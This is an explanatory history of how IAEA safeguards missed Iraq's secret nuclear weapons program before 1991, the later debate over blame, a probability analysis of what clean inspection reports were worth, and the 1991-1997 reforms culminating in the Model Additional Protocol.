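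In late June, Kay went to Baghdad with a second team to find the buried objects. The United States would not let him show its satellite images to the Iraqis, so they could say they did not know what he was talking about. At first he also followed the IAEA's usual practice of telling Iraq in advance where he wanted to go. On 23 June, guards turned the team away from a military camp at Abu Ghraib, where inspectors could hear heavy equipment moving. When Iraq let them in three days later, the camp was empty.

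Kay then decided to arrive without warning. On the evening of 27 June, he told his Iraqi escorts only that the team would drive "toward" a base it had already visited. The next morning his driver made a U-turn across the highway and stopped at the gate of another camp, at Fallujah. The commander refused to let the team in but allowed a few inspectors to climb a water tower just inside the fence. From there they saw nearly a hundred trucks leaving by a back exit too small to show up on the satellite images.

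Other inspectors drove about 30 km around the camp, caught up with the convoy and photographed it. Iraqi security men fired at them. Many of the loads were uncovered, and the pictures clearly showed parts of the electromagnets. When the inspectors demanded to see the convoy, Iraq assembled a different convoy and let them spend two days documenting that it held none of the equipment they had photographed.

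Some IAEA inspectors later told Kay he should not have made a surprise visit, because people would now expect the same of them and that could endanger their lives. Kay thought he would have lost his job if he had found nothing.

Inspectors also wiped surfaces at Tarmiya, and analysis of the swipes for microscopic particles found traces of nuclear material. Baute told PNNL that the finding helped force Iraq to admit what the site was for, because there was no reason for a factory making electrical equipment to contain nuclear material.

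By early July, international pressure for tougher sanctions was growing. On 7 July, as a third inspection began, Iraq handed over a list of equipment and admitted that it had worked on electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical enrichment and had separated plutonium. It also declared the hidden uranium. Inspectors then went into the desert, where Iraq had buried most of the equipment. Iraqis had tried to blow up some of the magnets, but the metal was too thick.

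Even then, Iraq maintained that it had complied with the NPT and its safeguards agreement. The IAEA's Board disagreed and adopted a resolution on Iraq's violation on 18 July. According to IAEA records, Australia's delegate called it the only such case in the treaty's history. Iraq also denied that it had ever tried to design a bomb, while moving the records of that work from place to place to keep them from inspectors.

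On 23 September, after a timely tip from inside Iraq, Kay's team of 45 entered a building in central Baghdad and found reports on the design of a nuclear weapon. Iraqi officials seized most of the papers and returned them about six hours later without those on bomb design, but the inspectors had kept a few.

The next day, the team found personnel and purchasing records in other buildings, across the street from hotels that inspectors had been using for months. Iraqi forces held the team in the car park for four days because it refused to give the records back. Inspectors read some of the documents to headquarters over the phone while television crews filmed the standoff. The team left with tens of thousands of pages.

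One progress report described work on an implosion bomb, which uses explosives to squeeze nuclear material until it can sustain a chain reaction. In October, Iraq admitted that it had done weapons research and had built Al Atheer partly for that work. Kay recalled that the Americans had bombed the site's cafeteria during the war instead of its main building, because Iraq had made the main building look unfinished.

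The records also showed that inspectors had started to overestimate the program. Iraqi scientists had said some of the electromagnetic machines had an "availability" of 35%, and inspectors took this to mean that the machines ran at full output 35% of the time. Monthly reports showed that the figure was only the share of each run that a machine spent collecting uranium, however little it collected. In November 1990, the eight machines at Tarmiya produced at about 5% of their design rate. Davis and Kay thought Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from enough material for a bomb. Albright, working from the Iraqi reports, later estimated that Iraq would have reached that point in 1995.

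### What Iraq kept back until 1994 and 1995

By the end of 1991, inspectors knew the outline of the program. Yet Iraq went on hiding important parts of it, even though the inspectors had almost unlimited rights of access and experts from many governments were helping them.

One was the laser program. In 1991, Iraqi officials had denied ever trying to enrich uranium with lasers. In May 1994, other governments told the IAEA that Iraq had tried it at Tuwaitha. When inspectors went to ask about it that summer, the Iraqis denied it for four days before admitting that a laser section at the site had been given the task in 1981.

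The work had achieved little, and inspectors found no sign that it had separated uranium. But Tuwaitha was the site they knew best, and the first team had set out to examine every part of it in May 1991. A small research project could leave few traces in a bombed and stripped building, and the inspectors needed information from outside Iraq to know what to ask about.

Iraq also controlled whom the inspectors met, although they had the right to interview anyone. For the centrifuge program, it supplied spokesmen who did not really understand the work. Rich Hooper, an IAEA inspector, told PNNL that some of the world's best centrifuge experts could not make sense of the one Iraqi design they had. About two years later, Iraq produced the right man, and he cleared up the confusion in five minutes. Hooper thought early interviews with the right people could have cut four years of work on the centrifuges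 to about four months.

The biggest disclosures came after Hussein Kamel defected in August 1995. Iraqi officials, presumably expecting him to talk, handed over more than 500,000 pages of documents from a farm and said he had ordered people to withhold them. They also gave up 17 tonnes of special steel and enough carbon fibre for more than 1,000 centrifuges.

Inspectors now learned how much foreign experts had helped Iraq and what Rashdiya had been used for. Defectors had identified the site in 1991, but inspectors had inspected it only briefly that summer, and Iraq had denied its importance ever since. In 1992, Davis and Kay had worried that Iraq was still hiding a centrifuge site, because the materials it had bought were more sophisticated than the centrifuges it had handed over.

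Iraq's own accounts show how much it had left out. In May 1992, it gave the IAEA a 72-page description of its nuclear program that it considered full and final. The version it delivered in March 1996 ran to more than 1,000 pages, according to the IAEA.

Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate (1997), in *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687*, counted 573 site inspections and 5,057 days of inspectors' work between May 1991 and July 1997, and argued that the IAEA should report that Iraq had met its obligations. At the old ceiling of 50 inspector-days a year, that much work would have covered one reactor for a century. The FAS compilation records that in 1998 the IAEA reported no indication of prohibited equipment, materials or activities in Iraq, but added that this was not the same as saying there were none.

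Kamel's defection also revealed the plan to divert the reactor fuel. Inspectors had accounted for all of it after the war, and a United Nations report on the eighth inspection recorded the removal of all 68 fresh Soviet elements that Iraq had planned to use. Their count was correct, but it could not show what Iraq had intended to do with the fuel. The last of the HEU left Iraq in February 1994, eighteen months before inspectors learned that Iraq had meant to make a bomb from it.

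## Whose failure it was, and what the clean reports had been worth

In October 1991, Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, asked the UN General Assembly how such a large program had escaped his agency's regular inspections. The Assembly's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the 33rd Meeting* (1991) gives his answer as three lessons: inspectors needed information about where to look, a clear right to go there, and powerful support if a state refused. All three had to come from governments, so Blix was politely telling his audience that the IAEA's members had not equipped it to find a secret program.

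Others have blamed the agency's own habits, national intelligence services, or the countries that sold Iraq equipment. These explanations overlap, but they differ on what anyone could have done before 1991.

### What governments said in 1991

Governments mostly blamed Iraq. The IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) records a Board meeting on 12 September at which the American governor, Richard Kennedy, complained that Iraq had "hoodwinked" the agency. Canada's governor said the concepts and practices of INFCIRC/153 were not to blame, because Iraq had deliberately set out to get around its commitments. This was a strange defence, since a verification system is meant to catch states that do that. Australia's governor, Michael Wilson, praised the inspectors for showing that the agency could deal with undeclared activity "given the appropriate tools", implying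 that it had lacked them before.

Iraq tried to blame the inspectors. It had secretly irradiated uranium in the IRT-5000, a reactor they visited regularly. Its representative wrote that the safeguards department had been "fully aware" of the reactor's specifications and should have asked the staff to record the irradiation. Germany's governor replied that a state that wanted to comply would have recorded it without being asked. That rebutted the excuse, but the inspectors had still failed to detect the misuse of a safeguarded reactor.

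At the IAEA's General Conference the following week, delegates were more worried about the system itself. The IAEA's *Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1991) shows that Britain's delegate said the findings raised "worrying questions about the effectiveness of safeguards in Iraq" and had asked the agency for an analysis. The IAEA's *Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1992) shows that two days later the Holy See's delegate asked whether the NPT relied too much on what national authorities chose to report. Finland's delegate came close to admitting that governments had shared the mistake, saying inspectors had revealed a situation that member states "had wanted to believe was unthinkable".

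On 20 September the conference condemned Iraq by 71 votes to 1, with 7 abstentions. Iraq, which cast the only vote against, called its breach "a purely technical issue".

### An approach that governments had agreed

Jacques Baute, who joined the IAEA's Iraq team after the discovery, told PNNL that critics of the agency were looking for a scapegoat. He argued that the inspectors had followed the approach the international community wanted, which assumed that NPT signatories would keep their word. In *Timeline Iraq*, Baute (2004) called the failure to look for deception "the mistake of the whole community".

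The negotiating history supports him, and so does a debate at the same meeting that condemned Iraq. South Africa had just joined the NPT, and African states wanted the Director General to verify that its list of nuclear material and plants was complete. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Three Hundred and Forty-First Plenary Meeting* (1992), India's delegate objected that neither the IAEA's statute nor INFCIRC/153 gave the agency such a role, and that checking whether South Africa had declared everything was up to the NPT's members.

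The request passed without a vote, but Brazil, supported by Argentina and Pakistan, then stated for the record that the request fell outside the Director General's mandate and should not set a precedent. The objectors were hardly typical, since none belonged to the NPT, but they were disputing the agency's right to check whether states' declarations were complete even after Iraq's concealment had been exposed.

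Some NPT members were wary too. Malaysia's delegate complained of efforts to add to safeguards "without due regard for the sanctity of treaties", and the Philippines' delegate said unannounced inspections would infringe national sovereignty.

A demand to search Iraq would probably have met more resistance in the 1980s. In the IAEA's *Personal Reflections*, Wilson doubted that special inspections would have had enough support even if the agency had raised suspicions. Iraq was at war with Iran until 1988, and some permanent members of the Security Council openly favoured Iraq.

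However, Baute's defence does not clear the agency completely. He conceded that it could have noticed from open sources in the late 1980s that Iraq was interested in centrifuges. If Iraq had then answered the agency's questions evasively, the agency could have told the Board.

The agency could also have said in its yearly statement that inspectors had not searched for undeclared plants. Nothing in INFCIRC/153 prevented it from doing so.

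### Findlay on the agency's culture

Trevor Findlay, a scholar of the IAEA at the University of Melbourne, has made the fullest case that the agency's own habits contributed to the failure. *Transforming Nuclear Safeguards Culture* (Findlay, 2022) examines its organisational culture, meaning the shared values and assumptions that staff come to accept as the way to do things. *Transforming IAEA Nuclear Safeguards Culture* (Findlay, 2021) uses culture to supplement the better-known political, institutional and technical explanations.

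His argument in *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* (Pursuit, 2022) starts with the negotiations of the early 1970s. South Africa's delegation proposed limiting safeguards to declared material. Other delegations defeated the proposal because a state that meant to cheat could leave things out of its declaration. The negotiators had therefore seen the problem and deliberately kept undeclared material within the agency's remit.

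Findlay thinks inspectors gradually lost sight of this, a process he calls "cultural drift". They concentrated on whether declarations were correct and stopped asking whether they were complete, until nuclear accounting became a "box-ticking exercise". The agency did not train or encourage them to look for signs of undeclared work. It also left special inspections unused for so long that people came to see them as too politically sensitive to request.

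He adds two psychological explanations. Nobody had caught a state in a major, deliberate violation before Iraq, so staff became complacent and expected the future to resemble the past. They also failed to act on warnings that did not fit this expectation, including press reports of Iraqi nuclear smuggling, Saddam Hussein's public statements about his nuclear ambitions, and Israel's attack on Osirak.

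The evidence for drift is fairly good. The agency wrote in 1983 that a state might fail to report material or plants, but it did little to check whether any state had done so. When Roger Richter described the gaps in its inspections in 1981, the agency's head of safeguards replied mainly by defending the checks at the reactor.

The argument about ignored warnings is weaker, because Findlay notes that inspectors were not allowed to use press reports to judge whether a state was complying. An inspector who read about Iraqi smuggling and did nothing may have been following the rules. How far this was a failure of culture depends on who wanted that restriction. Governments disliked the agency using information that had not come from the inspected state, which suggests they were largely responsible. But Baute said the agency could have looked at open sources "if only someone had the idea" to push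 it, which makes the restriction sound more like the agency's habit.

The agency's culture is also hard to separate from its members' wishes. According to the Vienna research centre VCDNP, Findlay said at a 2023 launch event for his book that safeguards culture had a political element from the start because states had negotiated, set up and paid for the system.

John Carlson, who ran Australia's safeguards office from 1989 to 2010, gives more practical reasons in his review of Findlay's book for the Australian Institute of International Affairs. The agency's workload was growing fast, it lacked suitable techniques for finding hidden plants, and its staff believed states would not accept a "police-like" operation. Carlson describes the focus on correctness as a choice and calls the neglect of completeness a "fateful decision". The point about techniques is strong, because the particle analysis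 that helped expose Tarmiya in 1991 was then new to the agency.

### What other governments knew

The IAEA's internal culture cannot explain why national intelligence services also missed most of the program. Wilson wrote that nobody had convincingly explained how an agency with no intelligence service could have found what national services had not. He thought critics had picked on a "relatively defenceless scapegoat", partly to distract from their own countries' exports to Iraq. The agency knew this but could not say so in public because it depended on the critics' governments.

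Wilson's argument works best for the electromagnetic program, which hardly anyone abroad had suspected. It works less well for the centrifuges, because Baute thought intelligence services in some countries knew of suspicious activity by Iraq. In the summer of 1991, after guards had kept inspectors out of Abu Ghraib, a delegate told the UN Security Council that the evidence against Iraq included "the long record of Iraqi attempts" to buy items illegally. Some of that record must have existed while the IAEA was still issuing clean statements. But governments did not share intelligence with the agency on a large scale until 1991.

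Wilson also criticised export policy. Documents found in Iraq showed that several advanced nuclear countries had allowed sales of relevant equipment, in some cases carelessly. He noted that Germany, Belgium and Switzerland had refused until 1990 to restrict nuclear sales to countries with comprehensive safeguards, and suggested that this restriction could have mattered. But Iraq would have qualified, because its comprehensive safeguards agreement dated from 1972. Exporters needed to ask what Iraq wanted the equipment for.

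So the blame differs for each part of the failure. Under the rules governments had set, the IAEA had almost no chance of finding the electromagnetic plants. It might have detected the centrifuge effort if governments had told it what they knew, or if its own staff had been allowed and encouraged to follow the trade press. The agency bears most responsibility for the wording of its yearly statement.

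### How much a clean report should change a belief

Kennedy recalled in *Personal Reflections* that some critics wanted to replace the safeguards system altogether. Whether that was reasonable depends partly on how much the clean reports had been worth. Probability theory gives a way to work this out:

odds of a hidden program after a clean report = odds before it × (chance of a clean report if there is a program ÷ chance of a clean report if there is none)

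Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a state has a hidden program, which means odds of 1 to 9. Inspectors visit only declared sites, so they would probably give the state a clean report even if it had such a program. Say the chance of a clean report is 0.95 if the state has a program and 0.99 if it doesn't, allowing for the occasional false alarm. A clean report then multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, which lowers the chance of a hidden program from 10% to about 9.6%.

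These numbers are only illustrative, but they can also show what happens when inspectors keep coming back or get better at finding hidden programs:

| Inspections, all with clean results | Chance of these results with a hidden program | Chance without one | Chance of a hidden program afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One visit to declared sites | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9.6% |
| Twenty visits, each with an independent chance of missing the program | 0.36 | 0.82 | 4.6% |
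| Twenty visits that all miss it for the same reason | 0.78 | 0.82 | 9.6% |
| One inspection able to find a hidden program 60% of the time | 0.40 | 0.99 | 4.3% |

Inspectors who visit twice a year make twenty visits in a decade. If each visit had an independent chance of finding the program, ten years of clean reports would be fairly reassuring. Visits have independent chances when inspectors draw a new random sample from a store each time.

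But the inspectors in Iraq kept missing the program for the same reason: it was in buildings they did not enter. Suppose 96% of hidden programs stay completely away from declared sites, and the other 4% are run so carelessly that inspectors catch them on the first visit. The first clean report rules out the careless ones. On later visits, inspectors only check for the same carelessness, so the chance of a hidden program stays at 9.6% after twenty visits or two hundred.

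The Iraqi case was not quite this extreme. Iraq misused a reactor that inspectors visited, and a well-timed visit might have exposed the misuse, so later visits were worth something. But a clean record can provide only limited reassurance. Even if half of all hidden programs left traces at declared sites and inspectors eventually found every trace, an endless run of clean reports could only lower the probability of a hidden program from 10% to about 5.3%.

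A single inspection that can find hidden programs 60% of the time does slightly better than twenty independent visits to declared sites. But 60% is hard to reach. Even with almost unlimited access, inspectors searched for Iraq's centrifuge centre for a long time.

### Why a long clean record persuades people

In the example, a state with no hidden program has a 99% chance of a clean report, and a state with one has a 95% chance, so a clean report does little to distinguish them. Someone who hears only the 99% figure may mistake it for the chance that a state with a clean report has no program.

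People also tend to count the inspections without asking whether they all share a weakness. Twenty reports look like twenty separate pieces of evidence, especially when they contain exact figures. An exact count of the fuel at Tuwaitha could easily make the whole assessment seem more thorough than it was.

The clean record also affected what people believed before they read the next report. Wilson recalled that for about two decades nobody seriously questioned the system, and confidence in it grew as more states joined the NPT. The lack of detected violations made cheating by members seem unlikely, so checking only what they declared seemed reasonable. But inspectors who checked only declarations were unlikely to find the violations that would have changed anyone's mind.

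People who were already suspicious had no reason to change their minds either. In the example, someone who starts at 50% ends up at 49% after a clean report. Israel and the IAEA's defenders could look at the same inspection results in 1981 and still disagree, because the results were such weak evidence on the question that divided them.

### What the checks did achieve

Defenders of the old system can fairly reply that inspectors were good at the job they had been given. Suppose the starting chance is again 10%, this time that a state has stolen fuel from a declared store. If inspectors counting the fuel would miss the theft only 5% of the time, one clean report lowers that chance to about 0.6%. The same visit can therefore be strong evidence that the declared fuel is still there and almost no evidence about a secret plant.

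Safeguards also made stealing the fuel risky. Iraq left its declared HEU alone through the 1980s and spent heavily on trying to enrich uranium instead. When its leaders decided to take the fuel, they planned to start just after an inspection, presumably because they expected inspectors to notice. The accounts were also useful after the war, because the 1991 teams knew from them exactly how much HEU they had to find.

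It is harder to know how far safeguards pushed Iraq onto this slower and more expensive path. Jaffar, who led the enrichment work, said Israel's raid on Osirak played a decisive part. Iraq also wanted enough weapon-grade uranium for a continuing supply of bombs, and the reactor fuel held enough for only one or perhaps two. Iraq might have built enrichment plants even if inspectors had not been counting the fuel. The inspections probably deserve more credit for protecting the fuel until 1990 than for Iraq's decision to enrich uranium.

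The better inspectors are at deterring theft of declared material, the more reason a government that wants a bomb has to build separate plants away from declared sites. A clean report from the declared sites is then even weaker evidence that no such plants exist.

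## The reforms of 1991 to 1997

The IAEA had some of the powers it needed to look for secret plants in Iraq but lacked others. Its Board of Governors could revive unused powers simply by deciding to, and began to do so in February 1992. New powers needed each state's consent, and governments did not agree on a model text until May 1997.

Diplomats had discussed stronger safeguards before anyone knew how large Iraq's program was. Mayhew's *Proactive or Reactive* says they drafted recommendations at the NPT's 1990 review conference but never formally adopted them. The discoveries in Iraq gave the idea political support.

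### Using the powers the IAEA already had

In the autumn of 1991, Hans Blix asked the Board to confirm that comprehensive safeguards agreements already allowed special inspections at places a state had not declared. He also planned a small unit, reporting directly to him, that would keep asking whether states' declarations were complete. He suggested that the evidence for a special inspection could come from scientific journals, export data or government intelligence, according to the Board records recounted in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010).

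On 25 February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the IAEA's right to conduct special inspections, but added that they "should only occur on rare occasions". Rosenthal and colleagues find this ambiguous. The Board may have expected few violations, or it may have wanted special inspections kept as a last resort even when the IAEA suspected a violation.

The decision did not mention intelligence, and the German and Belgian governors complained on the record about the omission. Governments had given the IAEA a great deal of intelligence about Iraq, but Rich Hooper told PNNL that the Board had accepted this only because it regarded the work there as disarmament rather than safeguards. In ordinary cases, the Board had always held that the IAEA should not use information that only some states could provide.

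The Board made a firmer change to the rules on new plants. Iraq's enrichment plants at Ash Sharqat and Al Furat were well advanced when the war began, but it had no firm obligation to report them, because it did not have to send the IAEA a design until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Blix wanted to hear about a plant as soon as a state decided to build it. India and Zaire objected that such early information was trivial and expensive to collect, and Germany asked how anyone would know what was relevant. The Board nevertheless called on states to report the decision to build, and to send a completed design questionnaire at least 180 days before construction started.

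A government that meant to hide a plant would still not report it. But if anyone found the plant half-built, the government could no longer claim that its report was not yet due. The new timetable applied only to states that wrote it into the detailed arrangements attached to their safeguards agreements.

Blix got much less on trade. In January 1992 his staff proposed that states report all their exports, imports and production of nuclear material, including raw uranium concentrate, and their trade in sensitive equipment. Inspectors would check that the equipment had reached the plant it was meant for. France's governor said that reports on uranium concentrate might have prevented what happened in Iraq. Others worried about the cost, and Mexico objected to using an equipment list drawn up by a small group of exporting countries. Blix asked the governors how much they would pay for confidence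 that the risk of proliferation was extremely small.

The scheme the Board approved in February 1993 was voluntary. It covered exports and imports of nuclear material, but only exports of the listed equipment, and it included no routine checks.

### South Africa: checking that nothing was missing

South Africa had run enrichment plants outside safeguards for years before it joined the NPT in July 1991. In its first declaration, it listed hundreds of kilograms of enriched uranium, which it had melted into ingots and locked in a safe. Inspectors could weigh the ingots, but to know whether any were missing, they had to work out how much enriched uranium the plants had produced in total.

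Inspectors would normally have compared the uranium-235 that went into a plant with the amounts in its product and waste. Hooper, who handled this part of the work, told PNNL that this comparison was impossible because almost all the uranium had ended up in waste that the operators considered worthless and had hauled away. Measuring the waste would not have helped much unless the measurements were very precise. If a plant had left 300 tonnes of waste uranium and the inspectors' estimate of its average enrichment was off by 0.01 percentage points, their figure for uranium-235 would be off by 30 kg, which is more than a significant quantity.

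Hooper instead reconstructed 15 years of the plant's operations from its detailed records, using hand calculators. The records survived only because the South Africans had ignored their own rules on how long to keep them. Forensic experts from the FBI and other countries' agencies dated samples of the records to check for forgery. Hooper gave his own estimate of what the plant could have made before he learned how much South Africa had declared, so the declared figure could not influence him.

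South Africa's declaration did not mention nuclear weapons, and arguably it did not have to if the country no longer had any. But inspectors had found a test shaft in the Kalahari Desert, under a concrete pad used for vehicle maintenance, and an abandoned laboratory just outside the fence of the Pelindaba nuclear site, and they pressed the government to explain both. In March 1993 the government disclosed that it had built six bombs and dismantled them. Rosenthal and colleagues think the inspectors' questions contributed to the decision to disclose.

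South Africa's government also promised in writing to let inspectors go anywhere at any time and speak to anyone. After checking the records and interviewing former staff, the IAEA reported finding no indication that South Africa's inventory was incomplete. This suitably cautious finding addressed completeness, which the IAEA had never tried to assess in Iraq. But it depended on records and witnesses that the government had chosen to provide, and a government hiding uranium could have burned the records.

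### North Korea: a false declaration and a refused inspection

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992. The country declared a small reactor at Yongbyon and a "radiochemical laboratory", which was really a large plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel. It said it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in one run, from a few dozen damaged fuel elements.

Inspectors asked North Korea to let them take samples by wiping surfaces inside the plant, as they had done in Iraq. North Korea agreed, although no rule yet required it to. Demetrius Perricos told PNNL that the North Koreans did not know how much the IAEA could learn from the samples.

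The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends on how long the fuel spent in a reactor. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays slowly into americium. Chemical separation removes the americium, so analysts can estimate the date of a separation from how much has built up since. The particles from Yongbyon appeared to come from separations at three different times. Some of the plutonium also had a mix of isotopes that did not match anything North Korea had declared.

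Radioactive waste from the plant would have helped show how much plutonium North Korea had really made. American satellite images showed two undeclared structures nearby that looked like waste stores. Inspectors recognised the layout from a site in Iraq, because the Soviet Union had supplied both countries. Later images showed that someone had covered one of the two North Korean sites with earth and planted trees on it.

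North Korea said the structures were military and refused to let inspectors in. In February 1993 Blix requested a special inspection, and when North Korea refused that too, he went to the Board and showed it the images. Rosenthal and colleagues write that the governors were "stunned to silence". The Board demanded that North Korea accept the inspection. Blix already had the power to request it. Hooper thought the more important result of the meeting was that everyone understood from then on that the IAEA could use intelligence from governments in ordinary safeguards work.

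North Korea still refused and threatened to leave the NPT. The Board reported the country to the UN Security Council, which could not make it comply either. In 1994 the United States negotiated a freeze on the Yongbyon plants, which IAEA inspectors monitored. The IAEA had found strong evidence that the declaration was false, but it could not say how much plutonium was missing.

### Programme 93+2

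In September 1992, while the North Korean dispute was developing, Blix asked the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a group of outside experts, to re-examine how the IAEA carried out safeguards. The group reported in April 1993 and recommended taking environmental samples, analysing published information and intelligence, and borrowing rules for inspecting suspect sites from the new Chemical Weapons Convention.

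The group also proposed that the IAEA could stop some of its frequent checks on used reactor fuel if it became better at finding secret reprocessing plants, since a state cannot make a bomb from that fuel without a plant to extract the plutonium. The proposal appealed to governments that wanted to save money.

The Board asked for a plan to test the recommendations and work out their cost and legal basis. It endorsed the plan in December 1993, and Hooper managed the project. The project was named Programme 93+2 for its two-year schedule, which the IAEA chose because it wanted results before the 1995 conference on extending the NPT.

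The largest task was to show that environmental sampling worked in ordinary conditions. Teams took samples in and around many kinds of nuclear plant, with help from about a dozen countries. They tried water, soil and vegetation, but swipes of surfaces gave the most consistent results. Hooper called sampling the most important technical measure ever introduced into safeguards. He invited every Board member to read the full results of the trials in his office, but only the Iranian and Israeli members came.

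In March 1995 the Board declared that the IAEA should verify both the correctness and the completeness of states' declarations, settling a question that governments had still disputed in 1991. Blix's staff had proposed aiming for "maximum assurance" that a state had no undeclared nuclear activities. The Board changed this to "credible assurance", a more modest aim that was easier to defend.

It was less clear what inspectors could do to provide this assurance. Spain argued that the existing agreements should be read in light of their purpose, while Egypt wanted a strict reading. The IAEA's staff were cautious, saying that each safeguards agreement was a bilateral treaty that the IAEA could not reinterpret alone.

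In May 1995 the IAEA divided the reforms into two parts. Part 1 needed no new legal authority. It included swipe sampling wherever inspectors already had access, satellite images, remote monitoring and research in published sources. Blix told the Board in June that he would go ahead with these measures, and the Board took note. Part 2 covered information about places that held no nuclear material, and access to them, and it required a new agreement with each state.

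Some governments told Blix that he could do everything with special inspections. Hooper disagreed because he thought the legal problem had always been getting information rather than physical access. For example, the old agreements did not oblige a state to describe a workshop that made centrifuge parts, so inspectors would have had no grounds for asking to enter it.

### What governments objected to

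The Board debated a full draft of the new agreement in June 1996. Of the 32 governments that spoke, 28 asked whether the new rules would apply to every country. Countries with large civil nuclear industries revived their old complaint about competition from the nuclear-weapon states. President Johnson had tried to answer that complaint in 1967 by offering to accept safeguards on American civil plants, according to *The Model Protocol Strengthening IAEA*. The United States, Britain and France now offered to accept some of the new measures too. India and Pakistan, which had not joined the NPT, were unwilling to accept any of them.

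Some states also complained about intrusion and expense. Germany warned in 1993 that the IAEA might come to look like an "international police force". Developing countries feared that inspections would use up money meant for technical aid. Brazil pointed out that one of its nuclear installations bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies, and asked whether inspectors would visit them all.

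The IAEA's staff had already dropped several proposals that they expected to fail:

- Reports on dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and other uses. Western European governments were the main opponents. They thought such reports would conflict with the free movement of goods inside the European Union, and expected the list to keep growing.
- Reports on all commercial, industrial and military activity near nuclear sites.
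- A right to interview people. This would have run into constitutional limits in many countries. Hooper also doubted its value, because South Africa had produced witnesses without any obligation to, while Iraq had delayed for years despite having one.

The first omission was serious because Iraq's centrifuge program had depended on dual-use goods. Hooper still called it "a big hole" years later, and said filling it would do more for safeguards than anything else.

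The Board gave the draft to Committee 24, which was open to all member states. About 75 states took part. The first session, in July 1996, broke down because many delegations had expected to spend a week on procedure and had not brought their technical experts. The October session went so badly that Hooper's colleagues doubted there would be an agreement.

President Clinton then telephoned the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, and they decided that they wanted an agreement. The heads of the two delegations quietly worked out compromises with other governments. In January 1997, to the astonishment of the IAEA's staff, they solved one problem after another. Mayhew credits the committee's success partly to its members, who carefully kept technical questions apart from politics. That may be true of the committee's discussions, but according to Hooper, Clinton and Kohl's political decision rescued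 them.

Many governments lacked the legal power to make private companies report their research or admit inspectors. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in the second volume of *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, explain that, as a compromise, the committee required governments to make "every reasonable effort" to obtain the information and access. The Board approved the Model Additional Protocol on 15 May 1997. Australia became the first country to sign an additional protocol, on 23 September, according to the introductory note to the IAEA's *International Atomic Energy Agency Draft Model Protocol* (1997).

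### What a state must report

Article 2 of the Protocol lists what a state must declare, and Article 3 sets the deadlines, as the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) explain. The first declaration is due within 180 days, and the state updates most of it every year.

The biggest change for a place like Tuwaitha is that the state must supply a map of each nuclear site and describe every building on it, including what the building is for. It must also report:

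- uranium mines and the plants that concentrate the ore, and stocks of raw uranium above ten tonnes;
- nuclear material that the IAEA has exempted from normal safeguards;
- research on the nuclear fuel cycle that the government funds, authorises or controls, even if it uses no nuclear material;
- factories that make certain nuclear equipment, such as centrifuge rotors and electromagnetic separators;
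- its general plans for nuclear development over the next ten years.

The state need only make every reasonable effort to find out about and report private research on enrichment and reprocessing. The same standard applies when the IAEA asks about a place outside a nuclear site that may be connected with the site's work. This second rule restores a little of the dropped proposal on neighbouring activities, but the IAEA has to know which place to ask about.

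The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1998) requires exporting states to report sales of specialised nuclear equipment every quarter, with the intended destination. Importing states do not routinely report their purchases, but they must confirm the details of an exporting state's report if the IAEA asks. The IAEA can then compare the two accounts, but only if the exporting state has reported the sale.

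### Where inspectors may go, and when

Journalists often describe the Protocol as allowing inspections "anytime, anywhere". Jacques Baute told PNNL that this misleads people about what the IAEA can do. Inspectors had nearly unlimited access in Iraq after 1991 because a ceasefire resolution imposed it. The Protocol's rules vary with the place:

| Place | Reason the IAEA needs | If the state cannot give access |
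|---|---|---|
| Any place on a nuclear site; mines; declared stocks of raw or exempted material | None specific to the place; the IAEA may choose places selectively to check for undeclared activity | No exception |
| Plants that the state says it has taken out of use | To confirm that they are out of use | No exception |
| Declared equipment factories and research centres outside nuclear sites | A question about the declaration, or an inconsistency | Every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means |
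| Anywhere else in the country | A question or inconsistency that environmental samples might resolve | Every reasonable effort at a nearby place or by other means |

The IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice of a visit, with its reasons. If inspectors are already visiting a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. Visits take place in working hours, and the state may send officials to accompany the inspectors. If there is a question or inconsistency, the state usually gets a chance to explain it before the inspectors visit.

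The Protocol also forbids the IAEA to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors cannot work through a list of every workshop in the country. The governments that insisted on this rule wanted to avoid another costly routine, but the rule may leave many declarations unchecked.

The last row of the table comes closest to "anywhere". However, the inspectors may at first only take samples, which must come from a particular location. If the samples do not resolve the question, the inspectors can look around and measure radiation. The IAEA would need the Board to approve the method before searching a whole region for traces of secret work.

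### Managed access

A state can ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets, keep a site safe and secure, or prevent inspectors from learning how to make nuclear weapons. The two sides then agree on what the inspectors may see. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the advisory group had recommended as a model, gives examples such as removing papers, covering equipment and logging off computers. It also lets a state limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random.

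Under the Protocol, these restrictions must not prevent the IAEA from giving credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity. For example, a company could cover the control panel of an enrichment machine and still let inspectors wipe the floor beside it for a sample. The sample can show whether someone has enriched uranium there without revealing how the machine works.

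Random selection protects secrets but gives less assurance. If a site has ten similar buildings and the inspectors may choose three, they have a 30% chance of entering the one where the state is hiding something. A report on the visit would need to give that figure, or readers would assume the inspectors had seen the whole site.

### The gaps Iraq used and what remains of them

The reforms of 1992 to 1997 answered most of the methods that Iraq had used, but none of the answers was complete:

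| Gap that Iraq used | Measure meant to close it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors could enter only four places at Tuwaitha | Descriptions of every building on a site, and access to any of them | A state can move small items in two hours, or do the work elsewhere |
| The largest plants were at undeclared sites | Satellite images, published sources, intelligence, sampling at places the IAEA names, special inspections | The IAEA must first suspect a place, and the state may refuse entry |
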